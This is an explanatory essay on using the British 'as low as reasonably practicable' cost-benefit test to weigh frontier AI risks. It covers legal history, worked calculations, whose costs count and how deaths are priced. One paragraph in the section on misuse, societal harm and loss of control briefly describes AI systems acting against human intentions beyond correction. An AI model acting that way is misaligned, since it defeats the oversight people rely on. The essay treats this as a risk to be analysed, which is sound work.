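# Pricing catastrophic and societal AI harms in an ALARP cost-benefit test

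## How the "reasonably practicable" test works and where money enters it

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Regulators call this person or organisation the duty-holder, which might be a mine owner or the operator of a chemical plant. The duty-holder must keep reducing the risk until the next safety measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would avert. That harm can include deaths, injuries and polluted rivers, so in hard cases analysts convert it into money to compare it with the cost of the measure.

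Writers on AI safety have begun to take an interest in ALARP. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar decision each time they release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The victims would mostly be third parties who don't work for the company, invest in it or buy from it. Whether ALARP can help that company depends on what the test requires and what must be in place before anyone calculates costs and benefits.

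### The 1949 ruling and the 1974 Act

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The side had a hidden defect and no timber support. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner's only defence was that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that if it had to support this roadway it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and ruled against the Board, because only some roadways needed support and the Board had never worked out which.

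Lord Justice Asquith described the calculation the Board should have made. The owner puts the "quantum of risk" on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The burden of proof is on the owner, who escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident. For an AI developer, that would mean before release, using the evidence available then.

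The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made the idea general, using the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main British regulator of workplace safety, treats this phrase as interchangeable with ALARP except in formal legal drafting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its guide for inspectors, describes the duty as owed both to employees and to everyone else. The duty is goal-based, meaning that Parliament set the objective and left the method to the duty-holder. A prescriptive rule would instead have fixed, for example, a maximum radiation dose.

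HSE says the duty-holder should adopt every measure except those that involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, rather than balance costs against benefits. It gives two extreme examples. It considers spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees obviously disproportionate. It considers spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously proportionate, although this second case is less clear than it looks.

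### Three regions of risk

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous activity could satisfy it if every further precaution were ruinously expensive. HSE addressed this with the Tolerability of Risk framework, first published in 1988 for nuclear power, which sorts risks into three regions. The top region contains unacceptable risks, which the regulator refuses whatever the activity's benefits, and its lower boundary is called the tolerability limit. The middle region contains risks that society will tolerate for the sake of the benefits, provided the duty-holder has made them ALARP. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, which the regulator does not usually press duty-holders to reduce further. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, Koessler and colleagues give the two boundaries as yearly chances of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

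A duty-holder whose risk falls in the middle region must still show that nothing more is reasonably practicable before the risk counts as ALARP. The legal duty also continues below the bottom boundary, so the Act still requires a cheap and effective measure against a tiny risk if one exists. Both points are commonly misread.

HSE soon extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which reported that the people consulted had accepted it as universally applicable. HSE has been more cautious about applying it to accidents that kill many people at once, which safety engineers call societal risk. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites with major accident hazards, has a second diagram for societal risk. A note beside the diagram states that current policy is not to enforce reductions where a risk is purely societal, and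 that operators should make low-cost improvements voluntarily. Enforcement is therefore firmer for risks to individuals than for the mass-casualty events that most concern people who write about frontier AI.

### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors compare the duty-holder's precautions with relevant good practice, which HSE defines as the standards it has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law" for a particular kind of case. HSE identifies these standards through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and safety professionals. A company that wants to do something different must show that its own measures control the risk at least as well. Nuclear inspectors take a similar approach. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy that lets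 them draw on codes of practice, published guidance and wider industry and international sources, although no statute prescribes any of these as good practice.

When a new technology has no good practice to compare with, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow whatever practice does exist as far as it applies, ask what more could reduce the risk, and weigh each further measure from "first principles". Judgement is often enough even then, because a cheap measure that removes a lot of risk is plainly required and a very expensive one that removes almost none plainly is not. Cost-benefit analysis may help in the unclear cases, which often arise in high-hazard industries or with new technology whose failure could be serious. Slides from a May 2006 meeting of the British pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2006), state more bluntly that novel situations "usually need quantification".

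HSE, the regulator, states in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the analysis "cannot form the sole argument of an ALARP decision" and cannot undermine existing standards. An earlier draft checklist, preserved as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), adds that the analysis cannot excuse a breach of statutory duty, an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering.

Leading companies also do not create good practice just by doing more than their rivals, and HSE lists the belief that they do among the fallacies about ALARP. A few firms may adopt stricter controls for reasons of their own, but HSE's inspectors should not enforce those controls on other firms until HSE has evaluated and recognised them. A firm may even relax a standard it set for itself to the accepted one.

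### The test as a formula

Where the analysis does go ahead, money enters on both sides. The sacrifice becomes a cost, and the reduction in risk becomes a benefit, priced at what the averted deaths, injuries and other damage are worth. The duty-holder may refuse a measure only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{risk removed} \times \text{value of the harm}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

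A measure's cost counts as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds the measure's benefit multiplied by the disproportion factor. A factor of 1 would give ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the benefit must at least equal the cost. ALARP uses a factor greater than 1. HSE lets the factor rise with the size of the risk but has never published a rule for setting it.

The 2004 checklist gives the example of a chemical plant process that could explode, killing 20 people and causing 40 major and 200 minor injuries. Engineers put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its life is 1 in 4,000. For each death, the checklist uses the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which comes from a study of what people would pay for small reductions in risk.

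| Harm | Number | Value of each | Loss if the plant explodes | Loss × 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £32,800,000 | £8,200 |

Eliminating the explosion risk is worth £8,200. Under the draft, a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000, and it would need to justify using any smaller factor. Suppose a new relief system would remove the whole risk for £50,000, about six times the benefit. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the company would have to install it under the ALARP test with a factor of 10. If the system cost £100,000, more than 12 times the benefit, the company would have a case for refusing, subject to the rest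 of the ALARP argument.

UKOPA's copy is marked as a draft of 30 July 2004 and warns that the three values needed confirmation before publication. Slides from UKOPA's 2006 meeting give an address for a checklist on HSE's website, so a public version existed by then. The prices are long out of date in any case. The draft offers the method only for "coarse screening" and leaves out inflation and discounting (giving less weight to costs and benefits further in the future).

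The example is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the probability of the accident. An explosion that would do £32.8 million of harm justifies only £82,000 of prevention because its chance of happening is 1 in 4,000. In HSE's "obvious" case, a company can spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. At the draft's prices, those deaths come to £187.5 million. If the explosion were as unlikely as the one at the chemical plant, preventing it would be worth about £47,000, or just under £470,000 with a factor of 10, and the company could refuse to spend the £1 million. Counting only deaths, and including the factor of 10, the formula justifies the spending only if the chance of the explosion is at least about 1 in 1,900 over the life of the plant. HSE gives no probability, so people who find the answer obvious are implicitly assuming a high one.

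A chemical engineer can defend a figure like 1 in 100,000 with failure rates for valves and vessels. If the true figure were ten times higher, the ceiling would rise from £82,000 to £820,000, so an AI developer who cannot say which of two such figures is right does not know which ceiling applies.

### A standard under revision

The gross disproportion test is disputed in the UK, where it originated. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a passage from the UK Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in *Baker v Quantum* that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. Nail's law firm had lobbied for almost exactly that wording, and Nail expects the change to matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

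Ministers have accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) blames a culture of risk aversion for taking ALARP too far. Its main example is a public dose target for nuclear sites of 0.02 millisieverts, against an average yearly dose from all sources of 2.6. The paper promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, with changes final before the end of 2026. This differs slightly from what the taskforce asked for, because a defined gross disproportion could still favour safety, while plain proportionality might bring the factor close to 1. By late September, according to an assessment that Wangmo reports, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

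The United States has a similar rule, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires nuclear operators to reduce radiation exposure below the legal limits where they can. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed eliminating this 50-year-old standard.

### How the test reached AI, and whether any law applies it there

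Koessler and colleagues discuss ALARP in considering how frontier developers should decide whether a risk is acceptable. They describe it as the middle tier in a system with two risk thresholds, but note that another criterion could fill that tier. They also report the standard complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. They worry more that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. This advice weighs against using the formula as a decision rule, because the formula depends on the same unreliable estimates.

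In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) approach AI safety cases from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and they think AI developers have adopted the term without enough of the method. They propose ALARP as the principle that lets a developer deploy a system despite some remaining risk, including a small chance of catastrophe, once reducing that risk further would be grossly disproportionate. They concede that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries derive their safety requirements from.

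Under HSE's approach, good practice settles most questions and cost-benefit analysis covers the rest. A frontier developer can draw on its own and its competitors' published safety policies, but no regulator has evaluated them and recognised them as sufficient. The developer would therefore reach the cost-benefit stage almost at once, and would rely on that stage for much of what HSE says cost-benefit analysis cannot settle alone.

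AI developers mostly do not use ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that an international standard on risk assessment lists ALARP among its techniques, while AI developers rely on capability thresholds and increasingly on marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Each developer picks its own baseline. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. These thresholds resemble HSE's upper boundary, but the companies made no matching promise to keep reducing the risks that fall below them.

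No law or regulator applies ALARP to the development of frontier AI models. The nearest rules concern AI at work. HSE says its remit covers the use of AI where it affects health and safety in workplaces, and AI in machinery and products for workplace use. Employers must assess those risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 6 of the 1974 Act places duties on suppliers of articles for use at work, and a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament confirms that it applies to AI software. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP? (2025)* applies the test to machine learning, but it examines an engineer's choice to rely on a complex model in safety-critical work.

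According to Koessler and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act calls for measures "proportionate to the risks" from the most powerful general-purpose models, and for remaining risks from high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Neither phrase includes the deliberate bias towards safety that gross disproportion adds to the "reasonably practicable" test.

One could argue that the 1974 Act also covers a stranger harmed by a model that a British AI laboratory released, because the laboratory is an employer and its duty to "everyone else" is not limited to people on its premises. HSE does not claim in its statement on AI that the Act reaches this far, and a developer who applies the test to that stranger does so voluntarily.

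## Whose losses and which costs go into the sum

The chemical plant calculation began with a list of deaths and injuries, so an engineer had to decide who was close enough to the plant to get hurt. An AI developer also has to decide who could get hurt, but those people may live on another continent and have never heard of the company. The developer must also decide which costs of a safety measure to count. The British rules on costs are lopsided, and this matters much more for AI than for chemicals.

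### The duty to people who are not employees

ALARP already protects third parties. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect, so far as is reasonably practicable, "persons not in his employment who may be affected" by the business. The same test therefore applies to a passer-by as to an employee. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, which HSE quotes in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Court of Appeal held that "risks" in this section means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was actually in danger.

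HSE says section 3 applies only if there is an employer or self-employed person, a risk to someone else's health or safety, and a link between that risk and how the duty-holder runs its business. An AI developer would probably contest the link, because a criminal using the model, not the developer, launches the attack. According to HSE, the link depends on the facts of each case, and control over the conditions and location of the work is very important but not always decisive. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has a good deal of control, because it can refuse requests and close accounts.

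The section covers only health and safety, so HSE excludes harms such as unpleasant smells that make nobody ill. A disinformation campaign that swings an election but injures no one would also fall outside it, and an analyst who includes that harm in an ALARP calculation is extending the test beyond the Act.

A company also cannot average the risks to its staff with the risks to its neighbours. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE told inspectors of hazardous sites to consider risks to workers and risks to outsiders separately, using the same steps for both. HSE has since withdrawn the note. In June 2025 it said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

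### Harm counts whoever suffers it, but cost does not

HSE's draft checklist, preserved by UKOPA, counts as benefits every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the "wider community", as well as avoided emergency service deployments. HSE also includes avoided evacuations, food bans and restrictions on land use. If a safeguard stops a cyberattack on a water company, the benefits would include the illness and emergency response it prevents.

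The rules for costs are much narrower. The duty-holder can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure, of training, and of lost production if the measure slows the plant down. It must subtract any savings, and HSE does not let it argue that it cannot afford the measure. Costs that fall on anyone else, including members of the public, do not count.

This omission seldom matters at a chemical plant, because a relief valve doesn't burden the neighbours, but many AI safeguards do burden the public. If a developer delays a model, restricts who may use it, or makes it refuse questions about dangerous biology, some of the people denied its help will be students and vaccine researchers.

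Suppose a developer could hold a model back for three months of extra testing. The delay would cost the company £20 million. Users would lose help worth £200 million to them, over and above what they would have paid for it. The testing would avert harm priced at £10 million. (All three figures are invented.) Under HSE's rules the ratio of cost to benefit is

$$\frac{20}{10} = 2$$

and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer must wait. If the users' loss counts as well, the ratio is

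$$\frac{20 + 200}{10} = 22$$

and the developer may release the model at once. The choice of whose costs to count has reversed the answer, with no change in the estimate of the danger.

HSE's version counts some of the public's loss through the company's lost sales. If a subscriber pays £20 a month for a service worth £50 to them, withdrawing it costs the developer up to £20 a month, which it can claim. The sum leaves out the subscriber's other £30 and hardly counts the losses of people who use the model for free.

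The checklist distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform can still be extracted afterwards, so the company can claim little more than interest on the delayed revenue. Delay hurts an AI developer more, because competitors keep releasing models and some customers never come back. The developer would have to show how much of its revenue is lost and how much is only deferred.

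### Should the forgone benefits count?

HSE left the public's benefits out of the sum. When it considered nuclear power, it addressed only the safeguards a station should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear electricity against the risks. On this view, society has already counted the benefits by allowing the activity, so an operator that cited them again to resist a safeguard would be counting them twice. Operators are also poor judges of how much the public needs their product. And if the public's benefits counted against safeguards, someone living beside a plant would get less protection simply because other people liked what it made.

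That division of labour works only if somebody takes on Parliament's role of weighing the benefits. A frontier developer normally decides for itself whether to release a model, without anything like the parliamentary debate over nuclear power. Leaving the benefits out of the ALARP sum may then mean that nobody outside the company ever decides whether they are large enough to justify the risk.

Ordinary government appraisal counts users' losses as well as companies'. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* describes cost-benefit analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing risk, "given its limited resources", and money that users lose comes out of those resources just as money that companies lose does. HSE's own practice is not entirely consistent. The main text of its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* lists lost convenience and reduced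 consumer choice among the costs of banning a product, but an appendix limits the costs of regulation to those that duty-holders cannot avoid.

The nuclear industry's complaint about ALARP is partly about this omission. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025), many stakeholders said that the resulting caution affects costs and time. The World Nuclear Association (2025) welcomed the final report and quoted its claim that efficient delivery of nuclear technology is essential to energy security and net zero. If caution delays a reactor and a gas plant runs for longer, the public bears a loss that the operator's ALARP sum doesn't include. The association represents companies that want to build reactors, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but its interest doesn't affect whether the sum omits this loss.

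Leaving out forgone benefits is hardest to defend when those benefits include saved lives. If a model would help doctors catch sepsis earlier, some patients it could have saved will die during the three months of testing. It seems odd to leave these deaths out of the sum when deaths from misuse are included.

HSE's inspectors had a rule for measures that move risk from one group to another. For example, a chemical company can protect its neighbours by storing a substance in drums instead of one large tank, but its workers then face more danger each time they change a drum. HSE told inspectors to offset the added risk against the benefit, but only as far as the duty-holder controls that risk. In another HSE example, a railway raises its fares and some passengers may drive instead, which is more dangerous. The railway does not have to consider this added risk, because it cannot control or reliably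 predict how people choose to travel. HSE thinks the government may properly consider it.

The sepsis patient looks more like the rail passenger than the drum handler, since a hospital decides how to treat its patients. The same reasoning rules out an argument a developer could otherwise make against almost any safeguard, that users will leave for a competitor whose model has fewer safeguards. Users may well leave, but the developer does not control the competitor.

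An analyst can account for both considerations by doing two sums. The first follows HSE and uses the developer's own costs to work out what the test would require of the developer. The second estimates what the public forgoes, listing deaths and injuries separately from lost convenience, and someone other than the developer can weigh it. In the invented example, that person would see that the decision depends on the £200 million, which is also the figure the company has most reason to inflate.

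### Where the exposed population ends

Engineers usually draw the boundary with a map. In UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, the exposed population is everyone within the hazard distances of a specified length of pipe, the hazard distance being how far a failure could reach. The analyst lists the ways the pipe could fail, multiplies the yearly frequency of each failure, $f_i$, by the number of casualties it would cause, $N_i$, and adds up the results:

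$$E = \sum_i f_i N_i$$

UKOPA's expectation value, $E$, is the expected number of casualties per year. A safety measure's benefit is the amount by which it lowers $E$. Calculating $N_i$ requires a hazard distance, and calculating $f_i$ requires a specified pipe length, because a longer pipe has more places to fail.

For an AI model, the analyst has to identify the people at risk from a scenario rather than a map, because the danger does not spread outwards from the developer's data centre. Someone in one country can use the model to attack a hospital in a second country while the servers sit in a third. A cyberattack might affect everyone who depends on systems running a particular piece of vulnerable software, which is a large group but one that an analyst can try to count. For an infectious pathogen, the group has no clear boundary, because the first victims infect others.

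HSE usually assesses the risk to hypothetical people who stand in a fixed relation to the hazard, rather than to actual people. For a nuclear site, its examples are a child who never leaves the nearest house and someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as anyone plausibly could. An AI analyst could still use this part of the conventional method by inventing similar people, such as a patient in intensive care when an attacker shuts down the hospital's computers. The analyst could then consider the risk to one badly placed individual, but would still not know how many such individuals there are.

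The analyst must also decide what counts as one activity. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site or an entire cross-country pipeline, so an operator can't meet it by dividing up its site. HSE offers the figure only for major industrial installations, but an AI company could divide its business in the same way. If it released ten models, each with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of such a disaster, each model would meet the limit, but the company's total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is above it. The unit should probably be everything one developer has in use at the same time.

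Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. HSE limits duty-holders' responsibility to risks that they can eliminate or control. Harm from published weights falls within that limit because the *Edwards* judgment requires the calculation to be made before the event, when the developer can still control the risk by choosing whether to publish. If responsibility ended when the developer gave up control, the least recoverable kind of release would need the least analysis. The exposed population should therefore include anyone whom the weights, or foreseeable modifications of them, could harm for as long as people use them. HSE also does not automatically exclude harm that appears after a job has finished.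 For example, if occupants fall ill after installers insulate their house with foam, HSE generally stays out of the dispute, but it may investigate a death or serious injury if a breach of section 3 was the probable cause.

Whether to count people abroad affects the sum more than any other choice. Section 3 sets no limit on where the affected person must be, but HSE's policy documents concern work in Great Britain, and it would be bold to read the section as creating a duty to someone in Brazil. An analyst who counted only people in Britain would include just under 1% of the world's population. For a harm that spread evenly around the world, this would shrink the estimated benefit of a safety measure more than a hundredfold, and a disproportion factor of 10 would not make up the difference. HSE accepts that some newer risks, such as the release of genetically modified organisms, need international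 action. For a model used worldwide, counting only domestic victims would amount to deciding the result in advance. The main estimate should therefore include foreign victims, with the domestic figure beside it for a national regulator that needs one.

### Misuse, societal harm and loss of control

People exposed to AI risks differ in whether they agreed to the risk and whether they get anything in return. British practice gives some weight to these differences. HSE sets the tolerability limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It also observes that people tolerate imposed risks far less readily than those they choose.

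Misuse means harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. The people at risk are the attacker's targets and anyone else the attack reaches. They have not consented, and most will not know they were at risk until the attack happens. Many of them may benefit from using AI, but that does not mean they benefit from the absence of a particular safeguard. Leaving out the safeguard benefits the developer, the attacker, and legitimate users whom it would have obstructed.

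Winners and losers overlap much more with societal harm. This means damage to shared conditions, such as public trust, elections or livelihoods, that an analyst cannot reduce to a count of injured people. (Engineers use "societal risk" for something different, the risk of mass-casualty accidents.) Someone may enjoy using a chatbot and also live in a country where nobody can tell which recordings of politicians are genuine. Users agreed to the company's terms but not to the combined effect of everyone else's use, which also reaches people who avoid AI altogether. Economists call this an external cost, a loss that an activity causes to third parties and that its operator does not pay. The overlap is also uneven, as when a translator may lose a living to software that saves thousands of other people a small fee.

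Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In the worst versions everyone is exposed, including the developer's staff and investors and, if the damage is permanent, future generations. A researcher who takes a job at the company has arguably accepted some of this risk, but only on their own behalf. The developer's own exposure gives it a reason to be careful, but a weak one from society's point of view. Its staff and investors are a tiny fraction of those who would suffer, and they stand to collect a large share of the profits.

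None of these people can easily opt out. HSE made a similar point about older technology when it noted that someone who refuses to travel by car or plane may find their job prospects severely restricted. HSE also says that calling a risk tolerable does not mean everyone would agree to have it imposed on them.

### Gains that could compensate the losers

Cost-benefit analysis has a standard way to proceed without everyone's agreement. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay the compensation.

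For example, the chemical company that refuses to install the £100,000 relief system saves that money and leaves other people with a risk priced at £8,200. It could pay them the £8,200 and still be £91,800 ahead, so the refusal passes the compensation test even if the company pays them nothing. The refusal also passes with ALARP's disproportion factor of 10, which raises the price of the risk to £82,000 but doesn't require the company to pay any of it to the people who bear the risk.

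The obvious objection to summing gains and losses across people is that it lets some people endanger others whenever they gain enough by it. A robbery would not become acceptable because the robber valued the money more than the victim did. Defenders usually reply that societies make thousands of such decisions, so gains and losses roughly even out for each person. This is plausible for road safety, where most people both drive and walk, but less so for AI misuse, where a patient in an attacked hospital may never get an offsetting gain. For some societal harms, a government could compensate the people who lose, for instance by taxing the companies that gain and supporting translators who lose work. After a catastrophic loss of control, there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

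According to the Ministry for Regulation's *Cost benefit analysis*, New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Act 2025 says that legislation should be expected to produce benefits exceeding its costs, and also stresses the importance of evaluating who is likely to benefit and who is likely to suffer. A developer could likewise list each group's gains and losses before adding them up.

HSE goes further because it starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The tolerability limit protects that right. It also makes the compensation test much easier to accept, provided that someone other than the beneficiary sets the limit. The 16 companies that promised in Seoul to define intolerable risks left it to themselves to set the limits.

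## Putting a money value on deaths and injuries

After listing the people an AI system could harm, an analyst has to put a price on each death and injury to calculate the benefit side of the ALARP test. The chemical plant calculation used a VPF of £1.25 million from 2003. Regulators have newer figures, but economists still disagree about how to derive them, so an AI developer who uses one is relying on a disputed method. The developer also has to decide whether the price should change when thousands die at once, when people particularly dread the risk, or when the victims live in a much poorer country.

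### What the figure measures

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average one of them will die, although there is a 37% chance that nobody will. If each would pay £25 to remove the risk, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent one expected death:

$$\text{VPF} = \frac{£25}{1/100{,}000} = £2.5 \text{ million}$$

Each person in the group has said how much other spending they would give up to be slightly safer, not what price they put on their own life. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) accordingly restricts its guidance to groups at risk and rules out using it for known individuals or compensation claims, so a developer could not use the £2.5 million figure to settle with a dead person's family. The Department for Transport's *2005 Valuation of the benefits of prevention of road accidents and casualties* describes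 its values as the benefits of preventing casualties, as distinct from the costs accidents actually cause.

The method works only for small risks. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 100 chance of death would be worth £25,000 to each person, and removing a 1 in 2 chance £1.25 million, which very few people have. As the risk grows, the answers depend more on what people can afford. Most misuse scenarios add only a tiny amount to any one person's risk, so the VPF suits them in this respect, but it suits the worst loss-of-control scenarios much less well.

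British figures also include some costs not based on willingness to pay. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1999), the minister Lord Whitty explained that the road safety values combined "human costs", meaning pain, grief and suffering, with lost output and medical costs. Only the human costs came from asking people what they would pay for small changes in risk.

### The current figures

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, prices a fatal injury at £2.264 million, of which £1.694 million is human cost. The British transport value is similar, at £2.153 million for 2024, according to *greenbook*, a software manual for government appraisal (Coverdale, 2026). For pipelines, UKOPA gets about £2.5 million by raising the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 in line with retail prices, and it tells operators to treat the result as a minimum.

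Other countries' figures vary widely. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, and Abelson (2025) reports an official Australian value of A$5.4 million.

| Source | Value of preventing one death | Year of the value |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workplace deaths | £2.264 million | 2025 |
| British transport, from Coverdale | £2.153 million | 2024 |
| UKOPA, pipelines | about £2.5 million | 2025 |
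| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| Australia, from Abelson | A$5.4 million | 2023 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the American figure is about £10.9 million, nearly five times HSE's. Higher American incomes explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the difference in method. American officials rely mainly on studies of how much extra employers pay workers to do dangerous jobs, while the British figure comes from a survey.

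Preventing a 1 in 4,000 chance of 20 deaths, as at the chemical plant, is worth about £11,000 at HSE's current price and about £55,000 at the American one. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £113,000 at HSE's price or £546,000 at the American one. An AI developer with offices in London and San Francisco could argue for either price, so it should choose one before it knows which safeguards that choice would require.

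HSE also prices injuries. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more costs £45,600, a shorter absence £1,300, and a work-related illness lasting a week or more £51,100. These figures are averages for British workplaces, and HSE advises users to check that its categories fit the case. The categories would fit badly if a cyberattack on a hospital left a patient paralysed.

Health economists measure lasting damage in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is one year of life in full health. Coverdale gives its cross-government value as £70,000 in 2024 prices. If an infection takes away a fifth of someone's health for 30 years, that person loses six QALYs, worth £420,000 before discounting. An analyst who counted only the deaths from an engineered disease could miss a large part of the harm.

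Counting years also raises the question of whether the value of preventing a death should depend on the victim's age. A cyberattack that shuts down intensive care may kill people who had little time left, while a new virus might kill children. British practice uses the same VPF at every age. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried doubling the value for under-18s in 2024 and withdrew the change in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. For AI, it seems better to keep one price per death and report the victims' likely ages beside the total.

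### How researchers obtained the British figure

In the 1990s, a team of British economists and psychologists asked people what they would pay for safety. Beattie and colleagues reported in 1998 that people offered much the same amount for risk reductions of quite different sizes. If someone would pay £50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and also £50 to remove a 3 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) three times as high as the second.

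Carthy and colleagues (1999) therefore split the question into easier parts. They first asked how much people would pay for a quick and certain cure for a moderate injury, and how much compensation would make up for suffering it. They then asked what risk of death people would accept in a medical treatment to avoid a bad injury. They chained the answers together to get a value for preventing a death.

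A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the chain works. Someone values avoiding an injury at £5,000 and would accept a treatment with a 1 in 200 risk of death to avoid it. The injury is then about one two-hundredth as bad as death, which puts the value of preventing death at

$$£5{,}000 \times 200 = £1 \text{ million}$$

If the same person would accept only a 1 in 1,000 risk, the answer becomes £5 million. Few people have firm views on the difference between those two risks, yet it multiplies the result by five. The main limitation of surveys like this, according to the OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, is that the choices are hypothetical, and people might not pay what they say they would.

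In 2015, Thomas and Vaughan argued in *Process Safety and Environmental Protection* that the study's method of chaining answers about two injuries was invalid and that the British VPF therefore lacked sound evidence. Chilton and five other members of the original team replied in the same journal, defending their work. Thomas (2019) wrote that the VPF "has now lost credibility", and The London Economic reported Thomas's complaint that it depended on a 22-year-old survey of just 167 people.

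British departments evidently disagree, since they still publish the figure. A reply to the criticism has been published, but 167 people is still a small sample for a number that governs spending on roads, railways and chemical plants, especially when small changes in an answer can move the result so much. An analyst can reasonably use the figure as a common reference point without believing it is accurate to within a factor of two.

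### The J-value

Thomas's alternative, the J-value, uses life expectancy and income instead of a survey about injuries. It represents a person's quality of life as

$$Q = G^q X$$

where $G$ is average income, $X$ is remaining life expectancy, and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much income matters compared with a longer life. Spending on safety lowers $G$ and raises $X$. The most that it is reasonable to spend is the amount that leaves $Q$ unchanged, and $J$ is the actual cost divided by that maximum. Thomas considers spending justified if $J$ is 1.0 or less.

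For someone with an income of £35,000, 40 years left to live and a $q$ of 0.2 (all invented figures), a safety measure that adds one day to their life expectancy is worth up to about £12 a year. The measure passes if it costs £6 a year, because $J$ is then 0.5, but fails if it costs £20 a year, because $J$ is then about 1.7.

Thomas calls the method "fully objective", which is too strong. If $q$ were 0.1 in this example, the maximum would double to £24 and the £20 measure would pass. Thomas can estimate $q$ from economic data, which is an advantage over asking people to imagine injuries, but the result still depends heavily on $q$, which nobody can observe directly. The formula is also an assumption about what makes people better off.

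According to The London Economic, the J-value method puts the value of preventing a death at £8.59 million, much closer to the American figure than to the British one. It can still require less spending than HSE's approach, because its cut-off at 1.0 leaves no room for gross disproportion. With HSE's figure and a disproportion factor of 10, a company might have to spend up to £22.6 million per expected death prevented, compared with at most £8.59 million under the J-value and its cut-off.

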